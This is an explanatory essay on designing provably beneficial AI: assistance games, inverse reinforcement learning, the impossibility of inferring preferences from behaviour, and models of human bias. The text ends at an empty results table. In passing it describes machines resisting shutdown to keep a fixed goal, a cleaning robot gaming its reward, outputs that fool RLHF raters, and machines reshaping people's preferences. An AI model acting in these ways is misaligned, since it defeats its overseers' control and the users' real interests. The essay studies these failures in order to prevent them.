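# Irrational, changing and malicious human preferences in the design of beneficial AI

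## Provably beneficial AI and the three difficulties

Research on provably beneficial AI aims to build machines for which one can prove, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with them than without them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has argued for this aim in talks, papers and a book since at least 2016. The machines he proposes have no goals of their own. They work to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. The design therefore depends heavily on the link between what people do and what they want. Three facts about people make that link less reliable: they act against their own preferences, their preferences change and a machine can change them, and some people want to harm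 others or give the machine false information.

### The trouble with fixed objectives

For most of the field's history, AI researchers have called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve the objective its designer supplies. Russell calls this the standard model, and control theory, operations research and much of economics share it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) grants that the model works well for a game such as Go, where the rules define winning. In the world at large, he argues, nobody can write down everything people care about, and a machine will pursue what the designer wrote. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt it has collected and clean it up again.

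A wrong objective is a nuisance in a weak machine, since the owner can switch the machine off and correct the objective. Russell is concerned with capable machines. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that is still running and has plenty of resources, so a capable machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from interfering, even without malice or consciousness. As Russell (2017) writes in *Provably Beneficial AI*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He traces the error to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own objectives. This definition suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but AI researchers applied it to machines too. He would rather judge machines by how far their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives.

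### Three principles

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, turns this into three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He means them as a guide for researchers, not as laws to program into a machine. Under the first, the machine values its own survival only as a means of being useful. The second, that the machine is uncertain of its objective, matters most. An uncertain machine can treat a person shouting at it to stop as evidence about its objective, while a machine that is certain has nothing to learn from the shout. Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. The proposal still needs people to keep supplying information while the machine runs, because if no further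 evidence could ever arrive, the machine could average over the possible objectives and pursue that average as a fixed objective.

The word "preference" has a broad technical sense here. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and then saying which is better, or that neither is. A preference is a ranking of such whole futures, and it covers anything the person might care about, including what happens to other people. In *If We Succeed* he extends the ranking to lotteries, which are sets of possible futures with a probability attached to each, so that it also covers risky choices. His earlier talks used the term human "values". He dropped it because it suggested that somebody would install an approved morality, whereas he wants a separate prediction of which life each person would prefer. He also admits that stable preferences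 over whole futures are an idealisation, since nobody is born with the preferences they have as an adult.

"Behaviour" is just as broad, and includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the objects and institutions that people have made. For example, a visitor from another planet could work out from an empty house that people put vases in the middle of tables because they do not want them to fall and break. The third principle also helps to give the term "preference" a meaning. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a person has a preference if it would make no difference to any choice the person makes or might make.

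He calls "provably" an aspiration rather than a promise. Engineers prove results about perfectly rigid beams, which do not exist, and the results are useful as long as real beams bend only a little. His own theorems similarly assume a rational human, which he concedes is probably a much worse approximation, since people are not even close to rational.

### Learning a reward function from behaviour

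Proving that an AI is beneficial requires a formal stand-in for what a person wants. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Russell thought of IRL in the late 1990s, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one but did not know what reward to give it.

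Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for each reward function the person might have and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Russell's example is an airline passenger who accepts a window seat without looking at the seat map. She would probably have looked if she strongly preferred the aisle, so the learner lowers the probability of that preference and raises the probability that she is indifferent or likes the window.

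The word "probably" in that argument needs a model of how people choose. The simplest is that they always choose what is best for them, but then a single slip would rule out the truth. A common substitute is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward):

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, the sum runs over every available option b, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the chance of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. For a gap of 1, that is 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

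The same figures show how much a learner should infer from a choice. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that someone prefers tea to coffee by one unit or coffee to tea by one unit, and the person takes tea. If the learner assumes β = 1, its probability that the person prefers tea rises from 50% to 73%. If it assumes β = 3, the probability rises to 95%. Three choices of tea in a row at β = 1 are as strong evidence as one at β = 3. A learner that assumes too high a β will therefore be too confident about what the person prefers.

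Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this setting in a simulation where a person steered a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards were. They measured regret, the reward lost by following a policy other than the best one. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot set to expect random steering learned nothing from the demonstration, and one set to expect perfect steering could not distinguish between the many reward functions that led to the same route.

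### The assistance game

According to the same researchers, plain IRL has two gaps. The first, which is easy to close, is that the robot adopts the person's preferences as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone training a robot will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

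Their answer is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Its two players are a person and a machine.

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants. Both players know the prior from which θ comes. Only the person sees θ itself.
2. At each step both players act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state.
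3. Each step yields a reward that depends on θ, and this one reward counts for both players. The machine is thus trying to maximise something it cannot observe directly.
4. The machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by the chance that a person with that θ would have acted as this person did, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's policy can depend on the state, on θ and on the machine's current beliefs, but the machine's policy cannot depend on θ.

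A small example from the 2016 paper, which Russell retells with prices, shows what this adds to IRL. Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the machine's prior treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, Harriet on her own would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But the machine would take two staples as a sign that she likes staples much better and would make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. She therefore gives up two cents and makes one of each to signal her preferences more clearly. The machine then makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

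Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is, so Harriet should make two staples only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make two paperclips only if θ is above about 0.554. A machine that has solved the game infers from one of each that θ is somewhere near the middle, and its best reply is to make 50 of each. It never learns θ exactly, but it does what it would have done had it known. An IRL program that assumed Harriet was working alone would infer from the same move that she was exactly indifferent.

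Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that any such game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the best policies need only the current state and the machine's belief. This makes the game easier to solve, though still hard. The reduction assumes that the person and the machine can agree on their policies beforehand, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program the person.

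The basic guarantee, given in *If We Succeed* and Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the person, meaning that having it is at least as good as not having it. If the machine has the option of doing nothing, this follows because it picks the policy with the highest expected reward for the person, which cannot be lower than the expected reward of doing nothing. But the machine calculates that expectation from its prior, so Russell makes the result conditional on the prior's "support and bias". The support is the set of reward functions to which the prior gives any probability, and it must include the person's own. An unbiased prior, roughly, does not lean systematically away from the truth.

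*Human Compatible* shows that a machine can become certain of a wrong preference if it gives the true one no probability at the start. If the machine is certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, and the true figure is 12, it will end up sure that the figure is 25. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed, wrong objective and stops asking Harriet about her preferences. Russell proposes giving some probability to every logically possible preference, but admits that this is hard to do. Harriet might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 at weekends, which no single number can express, or she might care about something missing from the machine's list, such as the colour of the sky. In 2019 he knew of no working machine that could handle this.

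### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The widely used method of preference learning is a different one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect raters' judgments of a model's outputs, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and then train the original model to score well on it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, describes RLHF as part of the dominant way to train general assistants and explains how assistance games differ. In RLHF, raters only supply scores and the goal is a high score, so an output that fools the rater counts as a success. In an assistance game, the person is a player, and the machine's success depends on the person's actual reward, for which a judgment is only evidence. RLHF also gives a model little incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants, or to ask.

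Assistance games have had far less use, largely because they are hard to solve. Earlier ones had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible houses and the assistant wasn't told which one the builder had in mind. A simulated builder working alone finished 71% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the pair finished 80% and the builder needed only 158. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. This is good evidence that the computation is feasible at scale, but weaker evidence about human preferences, since each builder had one fixed goal, could see it, and meant no harm to anyone.

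### Irrational, changing, malicious

A slide in Russell's 2016 talk *AI: The Story So Far* describes humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". The same list appears in the 2017 talk under the heading "Reasons for working hard". Heterogeneity worries Russell least, because a machine can keep a separate model for each person.

He uses "irrationality" to mean that people's actions do not reflect their preferences. For example, the loser of a chess game made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose. He attributes much of this irrationality to people's limited computing power when decisions are enormously complex, and some of it to emotion. The basic assistance game assumes that the person knows θ and acts on it, and irrationality undermines the assumption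 that the person acts on it.

Changing preferences were added to the list later. Russell called preferences "plastic" in a 2019 talk that reuses the title *Provably Beneficial AI*, and *If We Succeed* names two problems that follow. One is whether the machine should serve the Harriet of 2022 or the Harriet of 2035. The other is that a machine might gradually mould her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Neither problem can arise under the 2016 definition, because θ is static. *Human Compatible* describes plasticity as a serious philosophical challenge to the idea of provably beneficial AI.

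In the later essays, Russell calls the nastiness on the slide "the preferences of evil individuals" and lists it among the open problems of acting for more than one person. It belongs there because a wish to harm someone else involves a second person. He uses the term negative altruism for gaining satisfaction from another person's loss of well-being, whether out of sadism or, more commonly, out of envy or pride. In the 2019 talk, he proposes to "zero out" such preferences, a position he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. People can also behave badly without having such preferences. An official who takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling wants his children to do well, and Russell expects a machine to learn that wish and find a harmless way to serve it.

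Malice can also refer to what people do to the system, rather than what they want for others. Russell's article for Science Focus, *How to make AI that works, for us*, points out that if a machine shares out help according to how strongly people feel, some will exaggerate their feelings to get more. They need not wish anyone ill, just as a sadist may report his preferences honestly. When one person and one machine share a reward, the person has every reason to be truthful, but that reason can disappear when several people compete for the machine's help. A malevolent person might also run a dangerous system that was not designed to satisfy anyone else's preferences, instead of deceiving one that was. Theorems about machines that solve assistance games offer no protection against such a system. Russell treats its use as a problem of enforcement, comparable to malware, and he is not optimistic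 about it.

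## Kasparov and the reversed goal: why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion in the 1990s, seemed to want to win his games. He played excellent moves, jumped up and down when he won, and was angry with himself when he lost. In a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Russell described another explanation that fits the same behaviour, in which Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so far from rational that he kept playing the best move instead. On this explanation, he was unhappy about winning, but his attempts to show it came out as celebration.

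Russell called this a straw man, and nobody believes it. But a machine needs a reason to reject it, and Kasparov's games do not provide one. The machine also cannot assume that people are perfectly rational, because it would then treat every losing move as a sign of wanting to lose. Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion, lost a match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, and at least once he played a move that guaranteed defeat. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the sensible reading that Lee wanted to win but could not calculate the right move. A machine that accepts this reading has allowed for mistakes, and it must then decide which of a person's actions are mistakes.

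### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), working at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can by itself reveal a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's actual policy π when p(R) = π, which means the pair correctly predicts everything the person does. Inferring the person's preferences means picking the right pair from all the compatible ones.

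Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming the learner already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Further observation would therefore not help. Researchers in IRL already knew of other ambiguities, but those are milder. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which action is best, so it does no harm if the learner cannot detect it. Some other ambiguities disappear once the learner has watched a rational person in enough different environments, but the ambiguity between wants and mistakes remains even then.

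Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. If a man drinks tea every morning, he may like tea, or he may like coffee and have a planner that makes him drink tea whatever he likes.

A Bayesian learner faces the same problem. To calculate how probable a behaviour is under a given reward function, it has to average over the planners the person might have, which requires a prior over planners. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is one way to supply that prior, since it fixes a single planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

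### Three explanations that fit anyone

The policy alone is enough to build three complete explanations of behaviour, each pairing a planner with a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. One of them uses a planner that ignores its input.

| Pair | How the person decides | What the person wants | Lee Sedol's losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the reward function | Nothing: every action has reward 0 | He did not care about the result |
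| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what he does: 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | He wanted to play that move |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything else: −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | It was the one move he did not want to play |

Each pair reproduces the policy exactly. In the greedy pair, for example, only the action in π has a reward of 1, so a planner that maximises reward always chooses it. But all three pairs would make a machine useless or harmful. A machine acting on the indifferent pair would have no reason to help Lee, and one acting on the greedy pair would help him keep making the same errors. One acting on the anti-greedy pair would try to prevent everything he does.

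Kasparov's case is an instance of a general construction. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative planner −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with someone's policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. If R is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and p is a planner that plays chess superbly, then (p, R) describes a Kasparov who wants to win, and (−p, −R) describes one who wants to lose but plans as if he wanted to win.

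### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many theories fit any set of facts, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Favouring simplicity generally gets around similar impossibility results in other kinds of learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not do so for inferring preferences from behaviour.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain the digits.

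The measure depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account of Kasparov and every rival account needs a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations need only short programs. These operations include running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, wrapping a policy in a planner that ignores its input, writing the reward function that gives 1 for following a policy, and flipping the signs of a planner-reward pair. Each takes a few lines in most ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own reverse, never adds more than c bits to the shortest program. How small c must be is a matter of judgment, and computer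 scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Given such a language, the proof is short:

1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the person's policy, whatever it happens to be.
2. Run its planner on its reward function, which gives the policy π.
3. Build any of the three degenerate pairs from π.

These steps add at most c bits, so each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the simplest possible pair. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

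The proof for the reversed pair is even shorter. Flipping both signs adds at most c bits, and flipping them again restores the original, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other. The two also predict the same behaviour, so no evidence can shift the odds between them. A Bayesian machine that begins with even odds on whether Kasparov wants to win or lose will still have even odds after watching every game he plays. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a gap of c bits as negligible. This is a little hasty, because a prior that halves the probability of a theory for each additional bit turns a gap of ten bits into odds of about 1,000 to 1. But their proof does not show which of the two Kasparovs the gap would favour.

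All of this is proved, given a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgments about what is a mistake, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They label this a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

- A sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of that effect for each person and each product.
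- Judgments about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore records somebody's particular standards as well as the behaviour.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes for a very long time without finding one.

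These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They give good reason to think that the sensible pair is complex, but a person's policy is extremely complex too, since a human brain produces it. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the wrong answers, but that depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program that yields the same behaviour. The shortest program may work by representing what the person wants and how they think, in which case the sensible pair might be the simplest of all. The prior would then favour it, though only by the few bits that separate it from its degenerate rivals.

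Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. One could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to make the other two pairs nearly as fast. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still admit mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as suggestive, but not conclusive, about the complexity penalties that machine learning researchers use in practice.

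### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine can decide the result of one of Kasparov's games, and the result he wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth −1. If he wants to win and the machine makes him lose, he gets −1 instead of 1, so the regret is 2. If the machine tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average, so the regret is 1 whichever result he wanted.

No policy can guarantee a lower regret than the coin. If the machine makes him win with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) if he wants to win and 2q if he wants to lose. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. A machine that cannot randomise has to choose one result, so its regret could be 2.

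Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the maximum possible regret. The reasoning is the same as with the coin. For any reward function R, a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the best and worst results achievable under R, so at least one of them must be at least half of that difference. Since behaviour rules out neither R nor −R, a machine that relies on behaviour alone cannot rule out a loss of this size.

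This is a worst case, and a machine with a sensible prior does far better on average. If it assigns a 1% probability to Kasparov wanting to lose, making him win has an expected regret of only 0.02. But the machine has to get that 1% from something other than his games. The guarantee for assistance games depends on a prior in the same way.

### Russell's reply

Russell accepts that people are irrational but thinks their behaviour can still reveal their preferences. In the interview he asks what it would mean to say that a chess player wants to win if he resigns every time he can checkmate in one move. He thinks it would mean nothing, because a person who always passes up an obvious way of getting something does not want it in any ordinary sense. Similarly, he thinks it would be "daft" to insist that someone who chooses a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the coal and is too stupid to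 take it. Russell attributes the general idea of flipping everything in an account of a person to the philosopher Donald Davidson, under the name radical interpretation. Russell objects that it "takes away the meaning of the word 'preference' altogether".

He proposes instead a minimal assumption of rationality, that when a choice is obvious, people will generally make the obvious choice. A machine can learn from the easy cases first and then move on to the hard ones. Economists already do something like this when they offer people a direct choice, such as a ham and cheese pizza or one with bubblegum and pineapple, and treat the answer as a true preference.

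This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inferring preferences is hopeless, but it does not refute the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation cannot supply. Minimal rationality is an assumption about the planner, and observation cannot supply it because a person with reversed wants and a reversed planner would also take the $1,000. Russell could answer that he is explaining what "preference" means, and that describing Kasparov as wanting to lose is a misuse of the word rather than a rival theory. That is a strong reason to adopt the assumption, but the designer still has to give the machine a definition of "preference", because the records of Kasparov's games do not contain one. When the interviewer named the paper, Russell replied, "I don't think we radically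 disagree", and suggested that the difference was one of emphasis.

The assumption also rules out less than it might seem to. It rules out the anti-greedy pair and the reversed Kasparov, because both get even the easiest choices wrong. It also rules out the indifferent planner, as long as the assumption covers what a person would do with other wants, because this planner would leave the $1,000 on the table if that were the policy. But it does not rule out the greedy pair, under which Lee Sedol makes the obvious choice every time, since what he wants at each moment is to play the move he plays.

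To rule out the greedy pair, we must also assume that people want the same things in hard cases as in easy ones. If Lee takes a win when he can see it, he presumably also wants to win when he can't see how. Russell relies on this assumption when he reasons from easy choices to hard ones, and it is very plausible in a board game. It helps less with someone who orders salad on Monday and cake on Tuesday, because both choices were easy and, under minimal rationality, both are evidence of what the person wants.

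It can also be hard to tell which choices are obvious. Russell remarks that at any moment during the interview he could have been trading stocks or protesting about climate change, but he kept talking because he had agreed to do the podcast. He thinks people live inside layers of such commitments, which leave them only a few options they seriously consider. A machine that did not know about the commitments might conclude from his failure to trade stocks that he dislikes money. In *Human Compatible*, Russell is similarly cautious about choices between vaguely described options, such as whether a school leaver would prefer to be a librarian or a coal miner. He treats such choices as indirect evidence of preferences and denies that they constitute them. This is consistent with his reply about Kasparov only if choices reveal preferences by definition in obvious cases and are evidence of them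 in the others.

Russell is not worried by the theorem because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from the same fact that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation, since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. *Human Compatible* suggests that these assumptions might come from using one's own mind as a model of another's. A child can reason that if she wanted something, she would do what her mother is doing. Russell notes that machines lack this advantage, so human success is weaker grounds for optimism about machines than his interview answer implies.

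### How many assumptions, and from where?

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of normative assumptions will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. Algorithms that assume or learn a particular bias are attempts to supply these assumptions. People disagree about how small the set can be. One reader who commented on Armstrong's informal version argued that a few obvious constraints would be enough. That morning he had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this alone ruled out the reward functions that imply he wanted to stab himself, and that more examples like it would rule out more bad candidates.

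Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. By the time the constraints had excluded them all, he said, the designer would in effect have written the right reward function by hand. He asked to see the constraints spelled out, and the reader offered a scoring rule based mainly on accurate prediction of behaviour, high reward for what people do, and penalties on complexity. The greedy pair would do well on the first two of these, so Armstrong's objection seems to stand. He added that he did not want to abandon IRL, and that his research agenda was an attempt to define the missing assumptions, which he expected to be long and complicated work.

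Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, reached a similar view through what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers this wide open, even without practical limits on data or computing power.

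According to Christiano, accuracy, the usual standard for a model, is no use here. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate that person, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, so the model of human error is "the main affair". Christiano thinks simple error models can work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts that they can work for designing a city or running a company, where a machine that outperforms people would be most useful. He also suspects that, from the standpoint of cognitive science, the question of what a person really wants may not be well defined.

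An agent's internal reasoning is another possible source of evidence about its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a very strong hand against Bob and decides to call. She might want the money, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

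This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of the human brain have no labels. Even a complete description of an agent can be interpreted in several ways. Armstrong gives the example of a simple agent that presses one of two buttons until an outsider presses a third, then switches to the other. The outsider may have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it from a constraint, or changed what gives it pleasure. Nothing in the algorithm shows which interpretation is correct. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a rule for inferring preferences from it.

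Armstrong's later work moves from finding preferences to extending them. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he discusses how a machine should apply a concept it has learned to cases unlike its examples. A car in a slightly different colour is still a car, but when the machine's way of describing the world changes, it can be unclear how the old concept applies. He puts this problem at the centre of AI alignment because he thinks a machine's capabilities may at some point carry over to new situations much more easily than its values do. Russell's plan to start from obvious choices runs into the same problem, since it needs a rule for extending what a person wants in easy cases to cases where neither the person nor the machine can see the right answer.

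## Procrastinators and biased raters: inferring preferences with a model of human error

Behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so a learner also needs a model of the mistakes that comes from another source. Boltzmann rationality is a very simple model in which mistakes are random and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. It explains why someone sometimes picks the worse of two options, but not why they make the same mistake every day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A learner that allows only for random mistakes could predict this person's behaviour well and still conclude that the person values smoking.

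### Modelling procrastination

Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for two kinds of systematic error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may also make plans they later abandon, which the researchers model as hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a higher k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

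A naive person does not foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does. In the researchers' example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shop is on the shortest route to the café. Alice is naive, so she goes that way and gives in when she gets close to the doughnuts. Beth knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

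The learner applies Bayes' rule to everything it does not know about the person at once:

P(R, b, k, β, t | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, b, k, β, t) × P(R, b, k, β, t)

Here R is the reward function, b is what the person believes about the world, k is impatience, β is how reliably the person chooses well, and t is whether the person is a naive discounter, a sophisticated one or neither. The first term on the right is the probability that such a person would act this way, which the learner finds by simulating the person's planning, and the last term is the prior. The learner computes a probability for each combination of these values, so it allows for both the possibility that Alice gave in to temptation and the possibility that she wanted a doughnut all along but did not know about a nearer shop.

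In one test, the learner saw three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café by the longer route. A learner without a model of discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The learner with the model assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the café. When 50 people saw the same trips, 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. This near-even split shows only that people did not simply count visits. Among 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café, giving in to temptation was the top-rated explanation for Alice's route. Without that background, people more often suggested false beliefs or a plain preference.

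The researchers used human judges because nobody can look up a person's true preferences, and they wanted later work to find a better standard. People who share a learner's assumption about temptation will agree with the learner, whether or not the assumption is correct.

### The doughnut and the salad

Suppose someone chooses between a doughnut and a salad every lunchtime and takes the doughnut on 70% of days. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the doughnut's reward is higher than the salad's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because that difference would produce this record.

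A learner that models present bias, the tendency to give the present too much weight, can infer different preferences from the same record. Suppose the salad is worth 0, and the doughnut brings pleasure of 1.85 now and harm of 3 tomorrow. With k = 2, a day's delay divides the harm by three. At lunchtime the harm feels like 1, so the doughnut seems to be worth 1.85 − 1 = 0.85, and the person takes it on 70% of days. With the harm counted in full, the doughnut is worth 1.85 − 3 = −1.15, less than the salad. An assistant would stock up on doughnuts if it relied on the Boltzmann learner and hide them if it relied on the present-bias learner.

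Observing more lunches cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict 70%, but observing other choices can. If the person had to order lunch a day ahead, the pleasure would be one day away and the harm two days away. Discounting would reduce them to 1.85/3 = 0.62 and 3/5 = 0.60, so the person would order the doughnut only about half the time. The Boltzmann learner, which has no discounting, would still predict 70%.

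Advance orders could therefore show that the person discounts hyperbolically, but not that discounting is a mistake. The learner is built on the normative assumption that the person's real preferences are the undiscounted ones. Someone who was equally impatient and saw nothing wrong with it would leave the same records.

Researchers have since modelled other errors similarly. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who act sensibly on faulty memories, like someone who looks for a phone in odd places after forgetting where they left it. In their simulations, an agent has to remember an object it saw at the start of a maze. The learner needed fewer than 100 steps to infer how quickly the agent's memory decayed. It could then help train an assistant that gives a subtle reminder to an agent with mild memory loss and direct advice to one with severe loss. But the learner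 was given the layout of the maze and the form of the forgetting, and had to infer only the agent's rate. All explicit models of error have this limitation, because the designer has to include the right kind of error.

### Learning the errors from data

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A learner whose only model of human error is hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) warns that an assistant might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

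They tried to avoid such lists by training a neural network to learn the person's planner from data. The impossibility theorem rules this out without any assumptions, so they assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, they also told the learner what the person wants in some of the tasks, while in the other they gave it none of this information and assumed instead that the person plans almost optimally.

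The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, and others were naive or sophisticated procrastinators, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The learner saw 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known wants, it had the true rewards for 7,000 examples and inferred the other 1,000. In the other version, it started with a network that imitated an optimal planner and then adjusted it. The scores below show the reward a machine earned by planning for the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum possible.

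| Simulated person | Learner assumes optimal planning | Learner assumes Boltzmann rationality | Learned planner, some wants known | Learned planner, no wants known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
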